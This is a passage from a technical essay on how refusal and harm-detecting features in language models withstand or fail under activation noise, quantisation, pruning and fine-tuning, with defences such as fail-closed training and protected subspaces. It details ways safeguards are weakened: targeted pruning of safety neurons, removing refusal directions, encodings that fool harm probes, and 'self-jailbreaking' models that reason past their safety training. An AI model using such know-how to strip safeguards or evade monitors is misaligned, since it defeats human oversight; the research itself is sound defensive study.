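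Their clearest example is a shortcut that saves computation by setting small activations to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the smallest 25% raised perplexity only from 8.05 to 8.09, while the share of harmful requests answered rose from 0.2% to 28.9%. Zeroing 50% raised that share to 57.1% and perplexity to 8.57. However, the errors from zeroing depend on the activations, so they are not random.

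The theory of a single stored feature does not predict such large effects from random noise. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations that received the noise have 4,096 entries with a typical size of about 0.35, so their total length is about 22. If 25 features share this length equally, each has a strength of about 4.5 and a correction radius of about 2.2. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.075 typically shifts a reading by only 0.075. Even if the noise from all 32 layers added up independently, the shift would be about 0.4.

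So the noise probably doesn't overwhelm a finished harmfulness feature. It may instead corrupt the weaker features from which the model computes harmfulness, or later layers may amplify the noise. Both explanations fit the layer-by-layer results, in which noise did most of the damage in the first few layers and very little in later ones. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the average cosine similarity between the activations of harmful requests fell from 0.52 to 0.40, and these activations began to mix with those of harmless requests. However, *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the most vulnerable layer changed after robustness training.

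*Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found less of a gap between the loss of safety and the loss of general ability. The study added noise to the activations of Llama-3-8B in proportion to their natural spread, and both safety and ability declined gradually as the noise increased. At a noise level of 8%, average accuracy on eleven sets of general-ability questions fell from 67.8% to 60.6%, and the share of harmful requests answered rose from 10.7% to 20.3%. At 10%, the figures were 56.9% and 25.7%.

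Safety is harder to measure at high noise levels. At the highest level, three automatic judges rated 23%, 56% and 63% of answers harmful. One judge only checked for standard refusal phrases, so it would have counted garbled text as harmful.

### A safe region in the space of weights

The weights of a deployed model also change, for example when someone compresses or retrains it. We can treat all the weights as one point in a space with one dimension per weight, and ask how far this point can move before the model stops refusing harmful requests.

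In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four chat models in random directions and gave each altered model 80 harmful requests. Up to a certain distance, the models refused as before. Beyond it, refusal dropped abruptly, although the models still wrote fluent text. General ability, by contrast, declined gradually from the start. Peng and colleagues call the region in which the models keep refusing the "safety basin", and found that larger models had wider basins.

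The basin resembles the region around a codeword within which a decoder can correct errors, and ordinary tests don't measure its size. Before any change to the weights, each of the four models answered at most 2.5% of AdvBench's harmful requests. But when Peng and colleagues averaged safety over many random changes to the weights, the models differed clearly, with Llama-3-8B the most robust and Vicuna-7B the least. They also found that a small random change to the weights often stopped attack prompts from working. Successful attacks may therefore push a request only just past the point where the model stops refusing.

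Testing only random changes to the weights overestimates how robust safety features are, as it does for activations. *AsFT* (2025) reports that the safe region is much narrower along a harmful direction than along the direction in which safety training moved the weights. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that a single large training step can move the weights out of the region even if many small steps would keep them inside.

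### Why some curves have a threshold and others do not

The sharp drop that Peng and colleagues found and the gradual decline in Llama-3-8B can both occur, despite their apparent conflict, if each request has its own margin, the distance between its reading and the point at which the model stops refusing. The model then refuses a given request until the disturbance passes a threshold. A refusal rate averages over many requests, so its curve depends on how their margins are distributed.

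Suppose the margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a disturbance lowers all of them equally. If the average margin is 4, the model still refuses about 98% of requests after a disturbance of 2, but only 50% after 4 and 2% after 6. If the average margin is 0, the model refuses half of the requests before any disturbance, and a disturbance of 0.25 lowers this to 40%. Blunt requests such as those in AdvBench probably have large margins, which would explain why the refusal rate stays flat and then drops suddenly. On a test full of borderline requests, the refusal rate should fall from the start.

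Direct evidence for this explanation comes from reward models, which score answers during the training of language models. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) examines how often rounding a reward model's weights flips its preference between two answers. If rounding adds random noise with standard deviation σ to the margin (the difference between the two scores), the preference flips with a probability of 16% at a margin of σ and 2.3% at 2σ. In each of the 30 combinations of model and rounding method, 89% to 100% of the flips occurred at margins below 2σ.

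The rule was less reliable for language models that act as judges. For one 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did, including some with margins of 3σ to 5σ. A large margin therefore reduces the risk from rounding but does not eliminate it. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) cites a similar test of refusal by Razan and Shivam, who compared random noise in the weights with real 4-bit rounding and measured margins at the first token of the reply. As the explanation predicts, the refusals that broke were those with the smallest margins in the original model, but random noise again predicted fewer changes than rounding caused.

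### Rounding the weights

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, usually 8 or 4 instead of 16, so a model needs less memory. With 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values within its group. The rounding errors are small and affect nearly every weight, so we might expect them to act like random noise.

Safety features don't always survive disturbance. Liu and colleagues found that when Llama-3-8B's weights were reduced to 4 bits, its average accuracy fell 2.5 percentage points and the share of harmful requests it answered rose 10.3 points. When they added random noise to the weights instead, accuracy fell 2.9 points but the share of harmful requests answered rose only 4.0 points. With noise in the activations, accuracy fell 2.8 points and that share rose 3.5 points.

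Kaya made this comparison more carefully. He tested three small chat models and found two significant changes, in opposite directions. When the test supplied the opening words of a compliant answer, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued with harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0% for the original. On a set of disguised harmful requests, 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8%, down from 45.0% for the original. But it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so the drop didn't mean that it recognised harm better. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change.

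Kaya then altered the rounding error of each model that had changed. Some versions shuffled the positions of the errors, and others replaced them with Gaussian noise of the same size. Across six such random versions, the average change was close to zero for both models (+0.4 and −1.1 points). Reversing the sign of the real error appeared to reverse the change. Doubling or halving the error roughly doubled or halved the change.

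A linear reading behaves in the same way. Compliance shifts by about v·e, where e is the rounding error and v is the direction in weight space to which compliance is most sensitive. The tests showed no sign of a region in which small errors had no effect. Applying half of Llama-3.2-3B's rounding error lowered compliance by 5.8 points but hardly changed the model's ability to predict text. The original models complied with 18% and 45% of the requests, so many requests were probably close to the boundary between complying and refusing.

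Single random versions could still move Llama-3.2-3B by up to seven points in either direction, so the outcome for one compressed copy doesn't reliably predict the outcome for another. Averages can also hide large changes. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), a group of small models refused an average of 18.6% of harmless requests at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. But refusals rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. No change at 8 bits was significant.

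*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports the largest losses. It covers 51 combinations of six models and several compression formats. In ten of them, refusal fell by 11 to 68 points, while the quality of ordinary answers improved or fell by at most about two points. The worst case was a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-1B. At 5 bits or more, refusal never changed by more than three points.

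The two studies got different results for Llama-3.2-3B with AWQ, a 4-bit method that uses sample data to choose its rounding. Kadadekar found that refusal fell by 22.7 points, while Kaya found no significant change in compliance. They used different copies of the model and different requests, and Kaya's results show that either difference could matter.

### The refusal direction survives, but refusal may not

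In every compressed model that Kadadekar examined, the refusal direction had a cosine above 0.97 with the original. Reading along the old direction would therefore lose at most 3% of the signal, which is far too little to explain a 68-point drop in refusal. The direction also didn't distinguish the copies that had lost safety from the others.

A high cosine is hard to interpret without knowing how precisely researchers can estimate the direction. Varshney split his requests into two halves and estimated the refusal direction from each. Within the 4-bit model, the two estimates had an average cosine of 0.980. The cosine between the 4-bit model's direction and the original model's was only 0.965, so the direction had really rotated, by about 15 degrees. He detected no rotation at 8 bits.

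Such a small rotation can't explain much by itself. Kaya also measured where each request falls along the direction, which matters more. In Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit rounding moved the activations against the refusal direction, as we would expect from a model that complies more often. But in some other altered copies, the activations moved nearly as far without the model complying more. The refusal direction is therefore only part of the mechanism. Compression might weaken the recognition of harm in earlier layers, or change how later layers use the refusal signal.

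### Pruning and the share of weights that matters

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) pruned half the weights of Llama-2-7B. When they removed the smallest weights, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose from 16% to 60%. The share rose only to 17% when they used Wanda, a method that chooses weights by both their size and how active their inputs are.

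The Wanda copy had nevertheless become easier to attack. With hostile text added to the requests, its failure rate rose from 9% to 24%. A smaller margin should have this effect, because ordinary requests stay on the safe side while a push that used to be too weak now succeeds. One direction still controlled refusal in the pruned models, but pruning had moved the best place to read it to another token or layer in most of them, whereas quantisation did not move it. A probe that reads a fixed position might therefore need retraining after pruning.

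Safe behaviour can depend on a small part of the network. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) summarises earlier work reporting that removing 1% to 5% of a model's neurons can badly weaken its safety with little effect on its general ability. Unit 42's *Introducing a New Angle on LLM Safety* also describes refusal as a thin layer, but Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells the external filters it recommends.

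Coding theory predicts that a feature stored in few neurons tolerates random damage but is vulnerable to targeted damage. If 3% of neurons carry refusal and 3% of all neurons fail at random, on average only 3% of the refusal neurons fail. Someone who knows which neurons carry refusal can disable all of them without disabling any more neurons than in the random case.

Pruning doesn't always weaken safety. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), removing weights behind unsafe answers raised a model's refusal rate from 55.7% to 93.2%. Liu and colleagues found that the layers pruning methods rank as important for safety were not consistently the ones where small disturbances weakened safety most. Compression also seems to affect safety-related neurons more than others. Kadadekar found that the 5% of neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless requests received 1.39 times as much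 rounding error as the rest. The difference was just as large in compressed copies that remained safe, so it can't explain why other copies failed.

### Harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new data, can weaken refusal even if the data contain nothing harmful. *Self-Jailbreaking* reports this for models trained on ordinary reasoning tasks, which afterwards used their reasoning to bypass their safety training. The theory of stored features explains little about such cases, because the model may still detect that a request is harmful and then generate an argument for complying.

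The safety basin is a partial explanation. Peng and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed safety only when it moved the weights out of the basin. Training on harmful examples alone moved them out, while adding safe examples preserved refusal. But ordinary training isn't designed to move the weights in a harmful direction, so the basin alone doesn't explain why training on reasoning tasks would move them out. If safety features share directions with ordinary ones, as *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* suggests, improving a useful skill could also alter refusal.

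### Probes and SAE features

A monitor's harm score should stay stable when only the wording of a request changes. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that a harm probe's score on Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at 0.98 when the researchers removed alarming words from harmful requests, so the probe had evidently learned more than a list of keywords.

Larger changes of form can defeat a probe. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* tests a content probe on requests written in various encodings. The probe appeared to work on fourteen encodings under a standard statistical test, but only two of these passed a stricter check, which compared its scores with those on encodings that the model could not possibly decode. A probe can thus appear robust because it responds to some incidental property of the text. If the model cannot decode an encoding, a missing harm signal would not be an error in the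 stored feature, since the model never computed it.

Probes seem to tolerate quantisation well. Varshney cites a study of 840 comparisons in which compression hardly changed how well probes ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, with a median loss of 0.002 to 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning was a much greater problem in the same study.

However, a detector that ranks requests well can still miss harmful ones. If compression lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, but harmful requests fall below a fixed threshold. Varshney showed this with artificial data: accuracy fell from 73.5% to 55.0% while the ranking stayed the same. Resetting the threshold recovered 91% of the loss. When he instead weakened the signal relative to the noise, resetting the threshold recovered only 17% to 37%.

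There is less evidence about SAE features. Varshney cites one experiment in which rounding a model to 7 bits slightly improved its prediction of text but damaged 18.7% of the active SAE features. The figure covers features of all kinds, so it doesn't show whether safety features are more or less fragile than others. It also doesn't separate damage to the model's own features from a mismatch between the altered model and an SAE trained on the original.

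A probe can remain stable even after a model stops refusing, because the probe reads one feature while refusal depends on further steps. If compression breaks the link between harm and refusal but leaves the harm feature intact, a monitor that reads this feature can still flag harmful requests that the model no longer refuses.

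## Can safety-critical features be protected better than the rest?

Engineers often give the important parts of a message a lower error probability than the rest, which is called unequal error protection. In a wireless network, for example, the signals that control transmission power often matter more than the data, so they need better protection. According to *Unequal Error Protection* (Borade, Nakiboğlu and Zheng, 2008), Masnick and Wolf were the first to study this systematically. Their codes protect different parts of a message against different numbers of errors. Neural networks can learn such codes. *Autoencoder-Based Unequal Error Protection Codes* (2021) divides messages into classes and measures the error probability of each class separately, whereas ordinary training lowers one average error.

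Borade and colleagues distinguish protecting a special message from protecting a special bit. Suppose a line flips 10% of bits at random, and ordinary messages travel as strings of 1,000 bits, about half of them ones. The sender encodes "emergency" as 1,000 zeros. That string arrives with about 100 ones, while ordinary messages arrive with about 500. If the receiver treats every string with fewer than 450 ones as an emergency, it misses an emergency with probability below 10⁻¹⁷⁰ and mistakes fewer than one in a thousand ordinary messages for one. For long codes, a scheme of this kind gives the special message the best protection possible, and the ordinary messages can still use the line's full capacity.

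The extra protection works in only one direction. An adversary has to flip 450 bits to hide an emergency, but about 50 well-chosen flips are enough to make an ordinary message look like an emergency. A safety monitor faces a similar trade-off between missing harmful requests and flagging harmless ones.

A feature such as "this request is harmful" is more like a special bit, because it can occur with any topic or language. Borade and colleagues prove that a special bit is much harder to protect. In a code that uses the line's full capacity, the error probability of even one bit cannot fall exponentially with the code's length. Half of the codewords have the bit at 0 and half at 1, and the received strings that decode to each half fill about half of the space. In many dimensions, adding even a thin margin around such a large region makes it cover almost the whole space, which leaves no room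 for the other half. The code must therefore carry less information to protect the bit. A network layer probably has enough spare capacity for this, since it has 4,096 numbers to hold the few hundred bits that specify its active features.

### The cost of reserved dimensions

The simplest kind of unequal protection gives the important data its own channel. In a layer, this means reserving a dimension for a feature, so that its direction is at right angles to those of all other features.

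Suppose 100 safety features each get their own dimension in our layer of 4,096, and a million other features share the remaining 3,996. The Welch bound on the other features' coherence rises by about 1.2%, from 0.01559 to 0.01579, and their lowest possible mean squared cross-talk rises by 2.5%. For random directions, Vompa's guarantee still covers 26 active features. Lack of room therefore doesn't prevent a network from protecting its safety features.

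A reserved dimension removes all cross-talk. In the earlier example, activating eight unrelated features lowered the harmfulness reading from 1 to 0.44. With a reserved dimension, the reading would stay at 1, but the correction radius would still be at most half the feature's strength.

To increase the radius, the network has to make the feature stronger. In the earlier example, 25 equally strong features shared a length of 64, which limited each one's correction radius to 6.4. If one of them is a safety feature three times as strong as each of the others, its strength rises from 12.8 to 33.4 and its radius rises to about 17. The strength of each other feature falls by 13%, to 11.1, but only when the safety feature is active.

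### Which features training protects

Ordinary training has no reason to reserve dimensions for safety, but it does protect some features more than others. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain how it chooses them. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the directions wᵢ may have any length and the sum includes feature i itself. Capacity is 1 for a feature at right angles to all others, 2/3 for each feature in the triangle, and close to 0 for a feature with many large overlaps. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a feature's capacity is never larger than its leverage, the share of a dimension that we met earlier. Since the leverages add up to at most m, so do the capacities.

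Features therefore compete for capacity. If a little more capacity for feature A would reduce the training loss more than the same amount for feature B, the network can lower its loss by moving capacity from B to A. At the minimum, the reduction in loss from a little more capacity is the same for all partly stored features. A feature gets a whole dimension if its reduction is still above this common level when its capacity reaches 1, and it gets no capacity if its reduction is below that level even at a capacity of 0.

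Scherlis and colleagues solve this exactly for a small network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared feature strengths. The weights in that sum are the features' importances. If one feature has importance V and n − 1 others have importance 1, it is certain to get a whole dimension when

V ≥ (n − 1)/(m − 1).

With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, a safety-critical feature has to be 244 times as important as each of the others to get a full dimension. If it is only as important as they are, it gets about 0.4% of a dimension.

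Importance in this model includes frequency, because the model scales every feature to have the same variance. If a safety feature is as strong as an ordinary feature when active but occurs a thousand times less often, its importance is a thousand times lower. Training would have to give it about 244,000 times the weight of an ordinary feature to guarantee it a dimension.

In other networks, even a very large weight in the loss may not give a feature its own dimension. When Scherlis and colleagues stored six features in three dimensions in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, some features still shared dimensions even though they were orders of magnitude more important than any other. A developer who wants a reserved dimension should therefore impose it directly instead of relying on a weight.

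### A test with one protected class

Stevinson and colleagues imposed such a constraint in their toy classifier. During training, they kept one class direction at right angles to all the others, while the others stayed in superposition with each other. When they attacked the network to make it mistake one unprotected class for another, the attacks left the protected class's inputs unchanged. Their formula predicts this, because the protected class has no overlap with either of the other two.

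The test shows that attackers gain nothing by using a protected feature against the others. A safety feature also has to withstand attacks on itself, and the same formula shows how much a reserved dimension helps against them. The table shows how far an attacker can move the result by changing a million feature strengths by a total length of 1, assuming the unprotected directions are evenly spread.

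| What the network or monitor checks | No feature protected | One protected | Both protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one feature exceeds a fixed threshold | 15.6 | 1 | – |
| Which of two features is stronger | 22.1 | 15.7 | 1.4 |

Protection therefore works very well for a monitor with a fixed threshold, but poorly if a model compares evidence of harm with unprotected evidence that the request is harmless. The attacker can still use overlapping features to strengthen the evidence of harmlessness, so developers would have to protect both kinds of evidence.

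### Keeping fine-tuning out of the refusal subspace

Language models don't come with labelled safety directions, so a method that protects them has to find them first. *RefusalGuard* (2026) protects an estimated refusal subspace while someone fine-tunes the model for another task. Fine-tuning here means learning small edits to the model's activations. For each edit, the method

1. takes the difference between the activations before and after the edit,
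2. projects this difference onto the refusal subspace, and
3. adds the squared length of the projection to the training loss.

The model can then learn freely in all other directions. This should restrict ordinary learning very little, since a random edit in 4,096 dimensions has only about 0.12% of its squared length in a five-dimensional subspace. In tests on Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B with three sets of harmful requests, the method reduced successful attacks more than any other method compared. The baseline was ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them.

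The penalty doesn't stop an edit from changing the features the model uses to compute harmfulness, or how later layers respond to the refusal signal. It also protects only against accidental damage, since someone who wants to remove refusal from a model with public weights can fine-tune it without the penalty.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that some separation can arise without an explicit constraint. In the study, LoRA corrections trained only on safety data to refuse harmful requests made models safer without reducing their performance. The paper attributes this to the corrections acting in a subspace nearly at right angles to the models' existing transformations, more so than corrections for other skills. Nothing keeps further fine-tuning out of that subspace, so a correction that is separate when developers add it can lose that separation later. This could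 reconcile the result with *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, which found no subspace that belonged to safety alone.

### Spreading a safety function over more neurons

Redundancy can also protect safety more than other functions. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) uses it to defend against attackers who disable the neurons that carry refusal. Every 200 training steps, the method fits a linear classifier in each layer to separate harmful from harmless requests, and selects the 5% of neurons that most strongly indicate a harmful request. It then sets these neurons to zero and trains the model to refuse harmful requests without them. As other neurons take over, the next round of classifiers identifies them, and the method disables them too.

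The defence was tested on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. An attack that prunes safety neurons got harmful answers to 81% to 89% of requests from the undefended models, but only 2% to 4% from the defended ones. When the defence used a fixed list of safety neurons instead of updating it, the attack's success rate against the Llama model rose from 4% to 29%. The defence also worked against attackers who knew how it worked and kept removing safety neurons as new ones took over.

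Five prompt-based attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. Accuracy on the fine-tuning tasks fell by one to seven percentage points. Gao and colleagues didn't measure how often the models refused harmless requests.

The paper's theorem on attack success assumes that an attacker succeeds by exploiting any one of s safety neurons, each with probability α, so the total risk is 1 − (1 − α)ˢ. With 100 neurons and α = 1%, the risk is 63%, and it falls to 18% if the defence puts 80 of them out of reach. Under this assumption, spreading the safety signal over more neurons would increase the risk, so the theorem doesn't explain why redundancy helps. Redundancy helps when an attacker has to disable most or all of the neurons.

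### Refusal that survives a partial failure

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) applies a similar idea to directions. A safety system fails closed if it denies requests when part of it fails, and fails open if it lets them through. Coalson and Hong argue that current models fail open, because removing one refusal direction is enough to disable refusal even though other directions also influence it.

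The training runs in ten rounds. Each round searches for a direction that controls refusal, removes it and all previously found directions from the activations, and trains the model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests without those directions. The model must also stay close to its original answers on 4,700 harmless requests.

This produced real redundancy in Llama-3-8B. When Coalson and Hong removed all ten directions from the trained model, it still answered only 1% of harmful requests. In a comparison model, each training round had removed only the newest direction. That model also had several directions that could cause refusal, but it answered 97% of harmful requests after all ten were removed. So having several refusal directions isn't enough; training also has to make them work without one another.

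If five mechanisms each fail independently with a probability of 20%, all five fail together only about three times in ten thousand. But the refusal directions in Llama-3-8B didn't fail independently, as every attack tested weakened all of the first five. An attack that appends an optimised string of tokens weakened each by 10% to 15%. Two attacks that rewrite the prompt weakened the first two directions by 53% to 58% and the other three by 25% to 45%. All refusal mechanisms may depend on the same recognition of harm, so an attack that prevents this recognition could disable them all at once.

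### Training against pushes on the activations

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes latent adversarial training (LAT), which can be used without knowing where a safety feature is. Ordinary adversarial training changes a model's input, whereas LAT adds a vector of limited length to the activations in a middle layer. It uses the vector that does the most damage and trains the model to behave correctly despite it. This can reveal failures for which nobody has yet found a prompt.

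In coding terms, LAT is meant to enlarge the region around each harmful request within which the model still refuses. If an attack can shift the activations by up to ε, the model has to refuse at every point within ε of a harmful request's activations. A model that does this will also refuse any harmless request whose activations lie in that region. Harmful and harmless requests can lie close together, so we should expect strong protection to make models refuse more harmless requests.

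Coalson and Hong's comparison shows such a drawback. They ran six attacks on each of five models, and gave each model 50 harmless requests from XSTest that look harmful, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The table shows their results averaged over the five models.

| Training | What the training disturbs | Attacks that succeed | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.4% | 92.4% |
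| Augmented refusal training | The answer, by starting it harmfully | 11.1% | 58.8% |
| CAT | The input embeddings | 4.5% | 46.4% |
| DeepRefusal | One refusal direction, by removing it | 3.3% | 59.6% |
| LAT | Activations inside the model | 2.1% | 61.2% |
| Fail-closed training | All refusal directions found so far | 1.6% | 79.6% |

The fail-closed method had the lowest average attack success, but its advantage over LAT was not statistically significant. It did much better on harmless requests, but its training data included 200 other requests from XSTest, which probably helped. The data used to preserve harmless behaviour clearly matters. In Gemma-2-2B, raising its weight in the loss from 0 to 2 increased the share of harmless requests answered from 40.8% to 94.5%, while attack success rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%.

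Fail-closed training also did worse in some cases than its average results suggest. Llama-2-7B answered 46% of the XSTest requests after this training, down from 72%. In Gemma-2-9B, an attack that scrambles word order still succeeded on 21.5% of harmful requests.

### Error-correcting codes for the weights

The methods above change what a model learns. Engineers can also protect the stored weights with an error-correcting code. Low voltage, ageing or radiation can flip memory bits, and attackers can flip them deliberately. Ordinary error-correcting memory adds check bits, or parity, and protects every bit equally. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) gives the important bits more protection. In an 8-bit weight, flipping the sign bit changes the value by 128 steps, compared with one step for the lowest bit.

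Their method finds the layers where random bit flips do the most damage and protects only the highest bits of each weight there. The strong version combines the top four bits of 12 weights with 88 parity bits to form a codeword, in which it can correct up to 12 errors. It stores the parity bits in the lowest bits of less sensitive layers, so the model needs no extra memory. If 6% of the protected bits flip at random and the parity bits stay intact, correction fails for about three codewords in a million. If 20% flip, it fails for 15% of codewords.

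With 6% of bits flipped in the protected layers, Llama-3.1-8B predicted text as well as before, with a perplexity of 7.95. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.9% to 51.9%. In that test, some of the parity data, which is used to correct errors, was in the damaged layers.

Deliberate bit flips show the difference between random and worst-case errors. An attack on the image classifier ResNet-18 flipped 500 chosen bits and reduced its accuracy from about 95% to 10.1%. A lighter code that could correct four errors per codeword didn't help when neighbouring weights shared a codeword. The attack put more than four errors in each of 22 codewords, including 14 in one of them, and accuracy stayed at 10.1%. Rahaman and colleagues then used a secret key to scramble the order in which weights were assigned to codewords. The same 500 flips now caused at most three errors per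 codeword, and the code restored accuracy to 94.9%.

The secret key makes a targeted attack affect the code like random noise, but only as long as the attacker doesn't know the key. Rahaman and colleagues found that an attacker with the key could overload codewords again, although each error did less damage than without the defence.

### Why a memory code cannot keep a model safe

A memory code checks whether the stored bits form a valid codeword, not what the model does with them. If someone overwrites 000 with 111 in the threefold repetition code, the decoder corrects nothing because 111 is also a valid codeword.

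Someone with permission to retrain a model can remove refusal, compute new parity for the new weights and save both. The error-correcting code will then protect the unsafe weights as reliably as it protected the safe ones. A secret key can prevent outsiders from computing valid parity, but it doesn't restrict anyone who holds it. It also doesn't help with public weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without checking the parity.

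Smaller changes might get past the code even without the key. In the tests on language models, the strong version protected only the top four bits of each weight, in at most 40% of the model. The lower four bits have no protection. Rounding weights to 4 bits discards roughly that much information, and it removed most refusals in one of the small models that Kadadekar tested. Rahaman and colleagues measured perplexity and accuracy on standard tests, not refusal, so their results don't show whether safety depends on the layers they protected.

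### When a protected feature is not enough

A feature with its own dimension can still fail if an attacker pushes the activations along its direction. But this attack is harder, because the attacker has to change how strongly the request registers as harmful and can no longer just combine many unrelated features that each overlap slightly with the protected one. Making the feature stronger means a larger push is needed, and a monitor can flag readings between "harmful" and "harmless".

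An attacker can also prevent the feature from becoming active. If the early layers don't recognise a coded request as harmful, the reserved dimension contains no signal to protect. Coalson and Hong found that all six attacks they tested weakened the original refusal direction, by up to 83%. Their measurement doesn't distinguish between other features cancelling the signal and earlier layers producing less of it. Repeating the measurement on a model with a reserved refusal direction would help separate these causes, because a reserved dimension prevents only the cancellation.

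If a harmful request goes undetected, the harmful answer may still activate the feature as the model writes it. Borade and colleagues found a similar second chance in communication. A special bit that cannot get strong protection at full capacity can get it if the sender sees what the receiver has decoded, because the sender can then raise an alarm about a mistake. A monitor that reads the activations at every token can likewise stop the answer after a missed request, provided that the harmful answer activates the feature.

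The feature may also be active and well protected while later layers don't use it. Shi and colleagues point out that the network need not use a feature just because researchers can describe it well in words. To test whether it does, researchers can change the feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes, as Coalson and Hong did with their refusal directions. A monitor that blocks the answer directly avoids the problem because it doesn't rely on later layers.

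Finally, a safety concept may not be a single direction that developers can separate from the rest. Earlier studies found up to five perpendicular directions that control refusal, and a harm direction that overlaps with moral concepts. A reserved subspace of 100 dimensions has plenty of room for several directions. But fail-closed training suggests that some safety mechanisms have no clear direction. The last five of its ten directions in Llama-3-8B were hardly active on any prompt, and the model kept refusing after all ten were removed. Coalson and Hong suspect that later training rounds created nonlinear mechanisms, which a reserved subspace would not cover.

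A network could compute harmfulness from many shared features and then write the result into a reserved dimension. Cross-talk in the layer that stores the result could no longer corrupt it, but an attacker could still interfere with the features used to compute it.
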